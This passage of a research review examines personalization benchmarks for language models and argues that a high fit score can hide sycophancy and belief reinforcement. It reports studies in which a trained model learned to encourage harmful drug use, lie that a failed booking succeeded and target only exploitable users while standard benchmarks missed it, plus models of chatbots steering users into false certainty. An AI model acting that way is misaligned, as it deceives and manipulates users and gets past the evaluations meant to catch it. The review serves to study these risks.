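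The most realistic test is *PRISM-X*, which brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later. Each of them talked to four models based on Llama without knowing which was which. One was unmodified, one had further training on everyone's PRISM ratings, and one had further training that also learned a code for each participant from that person's own ratings. The fourth had a description of the participant in its prompt. Participants chose the individually trained model's first answer 31.8% of the time, the jointly trained model's 28.5%, the unmodified model's 22.0% and the prompted model's 17.7%. (The prompted model wrote the shortest answers, which accounts for much of its poor result.)

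After full conversations, participants rated the jointly trained model 4.3 points higher than the unmodified one on a 100-point scale. Individual training added another 1.5 points, and the difference between the two trained models was not statistically significant in the rankings. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning what people in general like. Even the 1.5 points may not have come from learning that person's preferences, because the study had no wrong-user control, in which participants would have talked to a model trained for somebody else.

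### How much of it is noise

People are not entirely consistent, which limits how well any model can predict them. In *PRISM-X*, participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations, and their top-rated model was also their top-ranked one only 68.8% of the time. The average correlation between the two orders was 0.57, which means they agreed on nearly four in five pairs, ignoring ties. If a person's own ratings predict their rankings only that well, a score of 64% is not as poor as it looks.

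This is only a rough guide to the limit for PRISM. The four models in the follow-up were all versions of Llama, so choosing between their answers was probably harder than choosing between answers from PRISM's 21 models. But the participants gave both judgments in the same sitting, and they might have agreed with themselves less if asked again a few weeks later.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM where a participant gave two scores, 15 to 90 points apart, to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. The paper searched only for differences of at least 15 points, so the count can't show how common such inconsistencies are. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge answers that used stored memories, then repeat their judgments three days later. Their "slightly better" judgments were so inconsistent that the paper tested models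 only on the cases where someone had said "much better".

Differences between people's scores can also be misleading. *PEARL* calculated each participant's average rating for each model, and the standard deviation between participants was more than 13 points even for the model they agreed on most. Some of that variation reflects taste, but participants also asked different questions, and some people give higher slider ratings in general. None of these studies gives a single figure for how much of the variation is noise.

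### Whether raters prefer agreement

If models trained on these ratings mostly learn shared tastes, a shared taste for agreement could make them more sycophantic. *PRISM-X* found some evidence of this. GPT-5.4 graded the models' answers for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 10, and the two models trained on PRISM scored half a point higher than the other two. Participants also rated conversations 2.25 points higher for each additional point of sycophancy, after adjustment for length and three other traits. They rewarded specific, concrete answers about twice as much. The sycophancy score combined excessive agreement, unwarranted flattery and avoidance of disagreement, so it doesn't show how often the models endorsed something false.

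Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at this more closely in an audit of HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, but did not include PRISM. In HH-RLHF, which comes from Anthropic, crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two responses as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena collects votes from visitors to a public website who compare answers from two models.

The researchers used the judge described earlier, which labels the user's claim before it classifies the response. Here, it also scored how agreeable each response was, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. The gap for a dataset is

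$$\Delta = P\big(s(y^+) > s(y^-)\big) - P\big(s(y^+) < s(y^-)\big)$$

where $s$ is the agreeableness score, $y^+$ the response that the person preferred and $y^-$ the one they didn't. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, which gives a gap of +10.6%. The two were equally agreeable in the rest.

| Claims in the user's message | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
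|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, factual | +9.8% | +7.8% | +1.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

The overall gaps are small and partly harmless, since people should prefer an answer that agrees with them when they are right. The last row is more worrying because Chatbot Arena voters strongly favored the more agreeable answer when the user made an invalid moral claim, such as a bad excuse for treating a friend unfairly. Community Alignment annotators slightly favored the less agreeable answer in those cases. The importance of the claim had no consistent effect either, as the gap between low-stakes and high-stakes claims rose from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot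 Arena but fell from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the contrast may come from how each dataset asks for judgments. A visitor to Chatbot Arena picks a personal favorite, whereas an annotator for Community Alignment may think more about values. The contrast could also arise because the two answers in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one might also be better written. Another possible reason is that in Community Alignment, the two answers were equally agreeable in 70% of pairs, which left annotators few opportunities to favor agreement.

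Some of the table's smaller figures may be noise. Every category has more than 100 examples, but in one with only slightly more, −2.3% could not be distinguished from zero. Three of the audit's authors also helped create Community Alignment, the dataset with the best result, although it also had the smallest gap when two other models were used as judges.

The audit suggests how sycophancy could arise from reasonable judgments. If most claims in a dataset are valid, people will rightly prefer answers that agree with them, and a reward model might learn to favor agreement in general. The audit doesn't support the idea that human raters always reward flattery.

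### What PRISM's controversy conversations could show

Researchers could repeat the audit on PRISM if they labeled the users' claims for validity. The controversy-guided conversations would be the best place to start. There are 2,223 of them in the part of the dataset with equal numbers of each conversation type.

If a participant wrote that vaccines cause autism and two of the four answers agreed, the slider scores would show whether the participant preferred those two, and by how many points. Over many such conversations, researchers could compare how much people reward agreement with false claims and with true ones. The later turns would allow a stricter comparison, because both answers come from the same model and differ less in general quality. But the answers also tend to be more alike, so fewer pairs would contain one that agrees and one that doesn't.

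With the surveys, researchers could check whether people who said they cared a lot about facts still gave high scores to answers that confirmed their mistakes, which the audited datasets mostly don't allow. Each person had only two controversy-guided conversations, so this would work for groups but not for individuals. Researchers could also see whether a model gives in when a participant repeats a false claim. Because the participant's ratings decide which model continues the conversation, a preference for agreement could lead to more agreement in later turns.

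The labeling would be difficult because many controversial messages are questions, or depend on religious and moral values on which people disagree. The 50-word limit leaves little room for a careful correction. Kirk and colleagues found that participants also marked down refusals and phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", and a researcher would have to separate dislike of these from dislike of being corrected. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so researchers would learn more about the raters than about current assistants.

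Even with perfect labels, the ratings would only show how much people approved of an answer when they read it. Someone who gives 95 to an answer that confirms a false belief may have been just as sure of it beforehand. PRISM didn't ask participants how confident they were before and after a conversation, so it can't measure belief reinforcement. *PRISM-X* returned to the same people after two years to study their preferences and use of AI, but didn't examine whether the first conversations had changed their beliefs. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences can conflict with their own interests, such as when they want humanlike models despite evidence of harm. The original PRISM models also had no information about participants beyond the conversation, so the dataset can't show whether such information makes a model more sycophantic or less safe.

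## Benchmarks with simulated users and long histories

PRISM has few comparisons per person and none of the months of chats that a memory system has to deal with. Companies hold such chats but keep them private. Recruiting people to judge each new version of a method is also slow and expensive. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) calls human feedback like PRISM's a gold standard but considers it impractical to collect throughout a method's development. Many researchers therefore use simulated users, programs that stand in for people. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) generated chat histories for invented people for only about $2 per person per topic.

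### Users made from reward models

PersonalLLM is an early benchmark of this kind, and its users are simply ways of scoring answers. It has 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with eight answers from leading models of 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Zollo and colleagues had ten existing reward models score every answer. They then defined the score that user $i$ gives to answer $y$ as a weighted sum:

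$$R^i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w_b^i \cdot RM_b(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $RM_b$ is the score from reward model $b$, and $w_b^i$ is the weight that user $i$ puts on that score. Each user's weights add up to 1. Each new random set of weights defines a new user, so ten reward models are enough to simulate thousands of users.

Suppose there are only two reward models, and the prompt asks how to start running. One answer is a detailed training plan and the other is a short, encouraging note. Ana puts a weight of 0.8 on the first reward model and 0.2 on the second, while Ben's weights are 0.3 and 0.7. (All these numbers are invented.)

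| Answer | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training plan | 8 | 3 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Encouraging note | 5 | 7 | 5.4 | 6.4 |

Ana's score for the plan is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.0, so she prefers the plan, while Ben prefers the note. With these scores, a user prefers the note when their weight on the first reward model is below 4/7, or about 0.57. A personalized assistant has to infer from a few of Ben's choices that his weight is below that threshold.

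The simulated users often disagree. In populations of 1,000, the most popular answer won a majority for only about half of the prompts. When Zollo and colleagues instead gave one reward model short descriptions of 500 invented people and had it choose for each of them, the most popular answer won a majority for close to 90% of the prompts. Zollo and colleagues claim only that the task is hard enough to help researchers develop better methods, not that their simulated users behave like real people.

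The formula also limits what the users can disagree about. If all ten reward models score a flattering answer above a candid one, every user will prefer the flattering answer, because no weighted average can reverse a unanimous ranking. Zollo and colleagues also tried to collect answers that differed little in misinformation or toxicity, so that choices would reflect taste. This makes sense for studying taste, but it removes many cases in which a user's favorite answer is a bad one. A model can become less safe after training on PersonalLLM without its score there changing.

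### Preferences buried in long chats

PersonalLLM's users never say anything about themselves. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, in which a user reveals a preference early in a conversation and asks a related question at the end. For example, a user who dislikes jazz later asks what to do in New Orleans. The researchers chose questions for which an ordinary answer would probably go against the preference.

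PrefEval has 1,000 preference–question pairs on 20 everyday topics. Each preference comes in three forms, for a total of 3,000 pairs:

- The user states it in one sentence.
- The user accepts or rejects options that the assistant offers.
- The user mentions it in passing during a conversation of four to eight turns about something else.

Zhao and colleagues separated the preference from the question with up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated chats between real people and language models. They tested ten models, mostly from the Claude 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families. After ten turns of unrelated chat, or about 3,000 tokens, most of the models followed the preference less than 10% of the time.

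In many cases, the models still had the information. Zhao and colleagues added a sentence reminding the model to consider the user's preferences, and tested three stronger models on questions about where to eat while traveling.

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
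| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

After ten turns, Gemini nearly always used the preference when reminded but rarely did so otherwise. After 300 turns, the reminder helped only o1-preview. PrefEval therefore measures at least two abilities, finding a preference and realizing that it matters, and a single accuracy figure combines them.

An LLM judge graded the written answers with four yes-or-no checks: whether the answer violated the preference, acknowledged it, made up a different one, or was helpful. A manual review of 200 judgments found errors in 5%. The judge did not check whether the answers were true. This hardly matters when the preference is about jazz, but a model could pass all four checks while repeating a user's mistake.

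RealPref, the 2026 benchmark described earlier, makes the preferences harder to find. Each user has ten, and sometimes the only evidence of one is the good and bad experiences the user describes across several chats. The model also has to infer three preferences per user that never come up, for instance by guessing that someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics would also like eco-friendly cleaning products. Guo and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Scores fell as the histories got longer and the hints vaguer, and the inferred preferences were harder still. RealPref also requires preferences to be "value-free", which presumably excludes most of those an assistant should resist.

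### Users who change their minds

The PersonaMem series adds users whose preferences change. For version 1, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o write a dated life history for each of 20 invented people. For each topic, GPT-4o listed 20 hobbies that someone could plausibly go from disliking to liking, and randomly marked half as likes and half as dislikes. It then wrote later changes in preference, with reasons, and turned the history into chats. In one example, a user says he likes pizza, discovers a gluten allergy, and starts looking for gluten-free food. When he next asks what to eat, the model has to choose among four answers, only one of which fits his current situation. The others rely on outdated or irrelevant information.

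*PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 users who mostly reveal their preferences in passing. For example, a user might ask for help with an email that mentions where she likes to eat. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from records of what people liked, saved or skipped on social media.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 20 | 1,000 | 200 |
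| Source of the histories | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Real engagement records, expanded by GPT-5.5 |
| Length of history | Up to 1 million tokens | Up to 128,000 tokens | About 400,000 tokens on average, over 30 days |
| Existing models tested | 15, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek | 6, all from OpenAI | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in eight setups |
| Best overall score | 52% | 48% | 53.7% |

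The best scores on all three versions are around 50%, but the versions have different tasks, so the similar scores don't mean that models stopped improving. In version 1, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 1.5 Flash tied for first place, and random guessing would score 25%.

On average, the models in version 1 got 72% of questions right when asked to recall why a preference had changed, 62% when asked to trace how it had changed, and only 43% when asked to respond in line with the latest preference. A model can evidently recall a user's history and still give advice based on outdated preferences. When asked to suggest something the user hadn't tried, the models scored 18%, which is worse than guessing.

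Version 2 labels preferences by whether they match stereotypes about people with the user's background. The models scored 48.9% on stereotypical preferences, 41.6% on neutral ones and 33.0% on those that went against the stereotype. This suggests that some correct answers were guesses from demographics, which an overall score would count as knowledge of the individual. The models scored only 17.5% when they had to distinguish the user's own preferences from someone else's. They scored 40.1% on stable preferences and 35.4% on changing ones, but scores on the changing ones varied so much between models that the difference may not be meaningful.

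Jiang and colleagues also used 18,000 questions from version 2 to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to keep a short written memory of each user. The trained model scored 55% on the multiple-choice questions, better than GPT-5. The training rewarded answers that matched the user's recorded preferences. Most of these preferences are harmless, but the paper mentions a belief in astrology among the things an assistant might learn from a user's messages. An assistant trained this way could raise its score by learning to offer horoscopes to users who believe in astrology.

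Version 3 is closer to real life, but its users are synthetic. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools the records of about ten people with similar interests and draws each user's events from that pool. The records contain only hashtags, times and reactions. GPT-5.5 generated the names, personalities, messages and chats, which were checked against the records. During a test, the system has access only to events from before the question is asked.

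One task checks whether an assistant still relies on a short-term interest, such as planning a cruise, after it has expired. A retrieved fact about such an interest can be on topic but out of date. GPT-5.5 relied on expired interests in 25.7% of cases when given a written summary of the user, and in 51.4% when given facts retrieved by the memory system Mem0.

PersonaMem version 3, unlike its earlier versions and PrefEval, has a whole group of tasks that reward restraint in using what the assistant knows about the user. In one, the user has recently gone through a painful event such as a divorce or miscarriage, and the assistant should answer an unrelated question without mentioning it. Gemini 3.5 Flash revealed private information in 36.6% of its answers when it had the full history, but in only 6.5% with a written summary. Across three restraint tasks, the summary raised Gemini's score from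 57.0% to 69.9% but lowered GPT-5.5's from 75.4% to 71.0%.

These tasks show how much a score depends on what the designers consider good personalization. In RealPref, an answer can earn marks for mentioning the preference it uses. Version 3 treats remarks such as "I know you like X" as a serious failure, so a sentence that raises a model's score on RealPref could lower it on version 3. The introduction to version 3 also lists sycophancy as a form of over-personalization, but none of the tasks in the paper's results measures it.

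### Five checkpoints over 15 months

*DynamicMem* tests memory repeatedly as a user's record grows. Its ten invented users each leave about 1,770 traces in 16 apps over 15 months, including emails, purchases and workouts. Their possessions, habits and preferences change for reasons written into the script. For example, one user sets out at New Year to relieve back pain, and as a result gets home gym equipment, starts a strength routine three times a week, and develops a taste for structured workouts. At the end of each of five quarters, the system has to describe the user as of that date and do small tasks such as writing a reminder.

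An LLM judge scores each detail as

$$s = 0.8 \times \text{core} + 0.2 \times \frac{\text{detail}}{2}$$

where "core" is 1 if the main fact is right and 0 otherwise, and "detail" runs from 0 to 2. If a user's walk starts at 6:30 and the system says 6:35, the core is right and the detail is partly right, so the score is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. A system that gives last quarter's routine after the user has dropped it gets nothing for the parts that changed.

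The study compared five memory systems, all using GPT-5 mini to write the answers. Between the first and last checkpoints, their scores for describing the user fell by 4.4 to 16.7 points. The repeated tests also separated two abilities that an overall score combines, keeping facts that are still true and replacing facts that have changed. No system was best at both. A-Mem, which revises its notes as new information comes in, was best at retaining habits by the end, but its score on newly changed preferences fell from 89% at the second checkpoint to 39% at the fifth. The score for HippoRAG2, which adds new statements alongside the old ones, fell from 88% to 63%.

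The systems also had trouble recognizing when a habit was relevant. They scored more than 50% when asked to describe a habit, but less than 10% when they had to bring it up themselves, for instance at 9:15 on a Sunday, shortly before the user's weekly budget review. Because there were only ten users, these figures are better evidence of how memory systems fail than of how often they would fail for the general public.

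### When the new view is false

Benchmarks with changing users reward an assistant for keeping up with the changes. This is clearly right for tastes. An assistant should stop recommending ordinary pizza to someone who has given up gluten. The published examples in version 1 of PersonaMem cover topics like food, music and yoga classes, so the following item is invented, but it follows the benchmark's rules.

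In an early chat, a user says that antibiotics don't work on colds, so she just rests when she has one. Months later, she mentions that she took some leftover antibiotics during a cold and felt better within three days, and that she now believes they work. In a new chat, she says she has a cold coming on and a presentation on Friday, and asks what to do. The options are:

- **A:** Rest and drink plenty of fluids, since you don't take antibiotics for colds.
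- **B:** Antibiotics cleared up your last cold, so ask your doctor for a course today.
- **C:** Your pottery class would be a good way to relax before the presentation.
- **D:** You prefer to avoid doctors, so try to ignore it.

The answer that matches her current view is B. Option A matches her earlier view, C is irrelevant, and D contradicts her profile. But antibiotics don't affect the viruses that cause colds, and she probably got better because colds usually go away by themselves. Option A is the only one with sound medical advice, yet it is wrong according to the answer key because she no longer agrees with it. A model that chose B would get credit for adapting to the user, but it would also be sycophantic by the definition used here.

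The problem comes from treating a belief like a preference. If the user asks what she said about antibiotics, the assistant should report her new view accurately. If she asks what to do about a cold, it should remember that view and explain why it is mistaken. A better item would include an option that does this and count it as correct. For beliefs, unlike tastes, the designers would need to record whether each one is true as well as when the user adopted it.

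### A user the assistant cannot influence

These benchmarks provide good evidence about recall and adaptation. Because the designers write the simulated user's life, they know what was true of the user on any date and can give every model the same history. They can therefore show that a model missed a change, or noticed it but failed to act on it, which would be much harder with real chats. The benchmarks provide weaker evidence about how often such failures happen in practice, because language models wrote most of the histories and real people may reveal information about themselves differently.

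The same control prevents the assistant from affecting the user. Let $s_t$ be the user's tastes, habits and beliefs at time $t$, $e_t$ the events in the user's life, and $a_t$ the assistant's answer. In a scripted history, the user's next state is

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, e_t)$$

For a real person, it would be

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, e_t, a_t)$$

DynamicMem can't measure how an assistant's answers change the user, because the user's script is complete before the assistant answers. If one assistant praises everything the user buys and another points out that she is overspending, her finances and her attitude to money are still the same in both tests at the next checkpoint. The recorded behavior in version 3 of PersonaMem has the same limitation. In its feed-ranking task, the correct post is one that the user engaged with soon afterward, and there is no record of what she would have done if the assistant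 had put a different post first.

If the history is fixed in advance, a benchmark cannot measure belief reinforcement, however long the history is, because the assistant's answer $a_t$ cannot affect the user's later confidence. Some researchers have built simulated users that reply to the assistant and escalate, which at least lets one answer influence the next.

Sycophancy and safety erosion, by contrast, concern the assistant's answers, so a fixed history can be enough to test for them. Researchers could add false beliefs to a PersonaMem history and mark correcting them as the right response. They could also give a model the same dangerous request at each of DynamicMem's five checkpoints to see whether it refuses after three months of personal history but complies after 15.

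## Why a high fit score does not rule out harm

A benchmark with a scripted user can't show an assistant changing someone's mind, but researchers can work out when that would happen and how it would affect the score. The argument that a high fit score is compatible with harm has four premises:

1. A fit score rewards answers that the user approves of.
2. People sometimes approve of answers that mislead them.
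3. An assistant's answers can change what a person approves of later.
4. A score taken at one moment cannot distinguish an assistant that served a preference from one that produced it.

The first two are enough to show that a well-fitting answer can be harmful. The other two show that harm can also build up over time without lowering the score.

### What users approve of

The first premise fits some benchmarks better than others. PRISM measures approval directly, while LaMP scores output on how closely it resembles what a person wrote, whether or not that person would still agree with it.

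In some experiments, people have rated sycophantic answers higher, but the second premise does not depend on people enjoying flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) list other reasons people approve of bad answers. People may rate an answer before its bad effects appear, or be unable to see what the assistant did. For example, someone who reads that their flight is booked will be pleased if they can't see that the booking failed.

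Many preferences are harmless. If a user likes short answers or Thai food, matching that preference doesn't mislead them, and fit is most of what matters. *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment* (Tolety, Mika and colleagues) asks whether agreement is sycophantic at all when a question has no true answer. The argument that a high fit score can hide harm therefore applies only to beliefs that can be false and preferences that can hurt the user. But benchmarks such as RealPref mostly leave those out, so a high score is little evidence of how a model handles them.

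People can also value correction. PRISM's participants put factual answers near the top of what they wanted, and the audit of preference data found no general preference for flattery. For a user who rewards candor, personalization could make an assistant more candid. But it would not protect a user who rates every answer that disagrees with them poorly.

### Preferences that an assistant can influence

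Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, formalize the third premise. In their model, the user has a cognitive state $\theta$, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the assistant's actions can change it. If the user judges each action as it happens, the total reward over $H$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

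where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the assistant's action, and $R_{\theta_t}$ is the reward according to the user's state of mind at that step.

In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one earns the system a reward of −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that earns +100. The total is zero after two steps and positive after three, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him, even though he objected at the start.

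Using Bob's original preferences throughout would prevent this but cause a different problem. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on a reward model of one user, Charlie. If Charlie approved of his unhealthy thought patterns when the developers collected his preferences, the chatbot will keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. The personalized reward models described earlier carry this risk when they learn from old ratings.

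The paper compares eight rules for deciding whose judgment should count, and finds a flaw in each.

| Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The user's at each step | Can reward changing the user into someone easier to please |
| The user's at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so it rewards such changes even more |
| The user's at the start | Can lock in old views or make the later user miserable |
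| The one the user would have had without the AI | Gives up on improving the user's views, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| The user's at each step, with all influence forbidden | May leave the AI able to do almost nothing |
| The user's on the next action only | Still rewards tricks that work at once, such as clickbait |
| A single judgment chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the AI may still push the user away from it |
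| Every judgment the user could come to have, all of which must rate the AI at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

These toy examples prove that each rule can fail, but they don't show how often real assistants change people this way. Influence can also be good, and is often the purpose of seeing a tutor or therapist. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story about Bob with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable.

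The fourth premise therefore involves two questions that a single fit score cannot answer. The first is whether the assistant caused a preference, which Carroll and colleagues answer by comparing how the user's state develops with and without the assistant. The second is whether the change was acceptable, a moral question that data alone cannot settle.

### Ten agreeing answers

Take the user from the first section who believes that lime juice makes raw pork safe to eat. She is 60% sure, so her odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. Her assistant agrees whenever she brings it up. She treats each agreeing answer as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which means she thinks the assistant is one and a half times as likely to agree if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, each answer multiplies her odds by 1.5:

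$$\text{odds after } n \text{ answers} = \frac{0.6}{0.4} \times 1.5^{\,n}$$

Suppose she also rates every answer 90 out of 100, because each one is friendly and confirms what she thought.

| Agreeing answers so far | Her probability that the claim is true | Her rating of the latest answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | – |
| 1 | 0.69 | 90 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 90 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 90 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 90 |

Her mistake is using a ratio of 1.5. An assistant that agrees with everybody is as likely to agree with a false claim as with a true one, so the correct ratio is 1 and her estimate should still be 60%.

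Another user has been 99% sure of the same thing since childhood because his family always made the dish. He also rates the tenth answer 90. He and the woman now have the same belief and give the same rating, but only she got her certainty from the assistant. More ratings wouldn't reveal this, because hers never changed.

The result depends on her counting ten answers from one system as ten separate pieces of evidence. If she realized they all came from the same source and counted only the first, she would stop at 69%.

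### Models of belief spirals

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who reason perfectly from what they know. Each user starts out 50% confident in a false claim. In every round, she states an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her current belief. The chatbot privately draws two facts and reports on one. An impartial chatbot picks the fact at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic chatbot gives whichever response most increases her belief in the opinion she just stated, even if it has to make something up.

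Each fact is 1.5 times as likely to support the truth as the falsehood, so a user who trusts the chatbot updates by the same ratio as in the lime juice example. If she starts at 50%, she becomes 99% sure of the falsehood once she has seen 12 more answers for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues count this as a catastrophic spiral if it happens within 100 rounds. They varied the share of sycophantic responses from 0 to 100% and ran 10,000 conversations at each level.

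Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. They were significantly more common when only 10% of responses were sycophantic, and when all responses were, half the users spiraled. The other half became sure of the truth, but only because they happened to express it early. Chatbots that made up facts at random caused fewer spirals than sycophantic ones, so the feedback between the user's opinion and the chatbot's answers matters as well as the false information.

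Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies:

- **Only true facts:** The chatbot can choose which true fact to report but can't invent any. Spirals became less common, but still increased with sycophancy, because a chatbot can mislead by choosing which facts to leave out.
- **A warned user:** She knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how much from its answers. This reduced spirals a lot, but they stayed above the impartial level when 10–50% of responses were sycophantic. At higher levels, she noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot.

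Even when the chatbot told only the truth and the user was warned about sycophancy, spirals were more common than with an impartial chatbot once 20% of responses were sycophantic. When the user was warned, the truthful sycophant caused more spirals than the lying one, probably because it is harder to detect that facts have been selected than that they have been invented.

Chandra and colleagues seem to go too far in treating their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. The simulated user can't consult a doctor, friend or search engine, or leave the conversation. A real person might ignore the chatbot altogether, which is less rational in the model but safer. They also build sycophancy into the simulation, so it doesn't show that optimizing for fit would produce sycophancy.

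Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a similar result without any lying or flattery. In their model, the user states a hypothesis and the chatbot offers examples that would be typical if the hypothesis were true. The user assumes that the examples come from the real world. On average, her beliefs then go nowhere:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\big] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

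Here $h$ is a hypothesis, $d_0$ is what she already knew, and $d_1$ is the chatbot's example. The left side is her average belief after seeing the example, and the right side is her belief before seeing it.

A chatbot that supports whichever view each user expresses can make every user more certain without changing their average belief. Suppose 100 users are each 60% sure of a false claim. Over a long conversation with the chatbot, about 60 of them become almost certain of the falsehood and about 40 almost certain of the truth, so their average stays at 60%.

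Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a well-known puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then showed them more sequences. If someone guessed "increasing by 2", a chatbot that confirmed the guess might show 8-10-12. That sequence also fits the real rule, so it wouldn't reveal that the guess is too narrow.

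| Sequences shown | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever GPT-5.1 chose by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot had effects close to those of the chatbot instructed to confirm, although it had no such instructions. The evidence is stronger for confidence than for discovery. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences was not statistically significant, and the comparison between the default chatbot and random numbers was exploratory. More people also dropped out before the final rating in the random group (16.1%) than in the confirming group (1.8%). The puzzle took about five minutes and had no stakes, so people might respond differently when the belief is about their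 health or politics.

### Training for approval

Tolety and colleagues argue that naively maximizing personalization with today's methods will almost inevitably make models sycophantic, but the experiments so far support a weaker claim.

Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users wanted support for harmful behavior such as drug use and approved of answers that gave it. In another, the assistant tried to book a ticket and failed without the user seeing, and users tended to give a thumbs-down when it admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model encouraged the drug use and lied that the booking had succeeded.

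It is not very surprising that a model rewarded for harmful answers produces them. In a more important test, only 2% of the users in the therapy setting were easy to exploit. The model learned to identify these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while still treating the others appropriately. Each group got the answers it rewarded, which is personalization in the ordinary sense.

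Standard tests largely failed to detect the problem. Training often left scores on existing sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks unchanged even when every user was exploitable, and the differences disappeared when only 2% of users were. Those benchmarks don't contain the cues that trigger the behavior. An average fit score could even rise. If two users in every hundred rate harmful encouragement at 95 and would have rated honest advice at 40, the average rises by 1.1 points.

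Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data to training improved benchmark scores but barely reduced the harm. When another model filtered out bad conversations in the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about the booking but learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

The main weakness of the study by Williams and colleagues is that language models simulated all the users, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad answers. The researchers concede that one of their settings is unrealistic, but argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users also reward bad answers.

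Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether rewarding pleasant qualities makes a model more sycophantic. They chose 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write two grading rubrics for each, one that emphasized the value and one that emphasized its opposite. Their instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded it. The rubric emphasizing social harmony, for example, rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

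They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, another small model, separately on each rubric. For every prompt, the model wrote several answers, an LLM judge scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. After 1,000 steps, models trained on the emphasized values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test cases, compared with 36.93% for models trained on the opposite values. A model trained with a neutral judge did so in 37.89% of cases, so emphasizing a value raised the rate by only about 2 percentage points over that baseline.

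The effect was small, but the gap was positive for all 20 values. It was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points, and was still growing when training ended. However, the researchers had searched for values likely to cause sycophancy, and 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions. The experiment shows that a reasonable-sounding rubric can reward sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much personalization adds, because the training used no information about individual users.

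### Setting bounds

Nobody designed fit benchmarks as safety tests, and a high score isn't evidence of harm. A problem arises when a developer trains on fit or treats it as the main measure of a good assistant. Even *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, which argues for personalization, concedes that it risks manipulation, filter bubbles and value lock-in.

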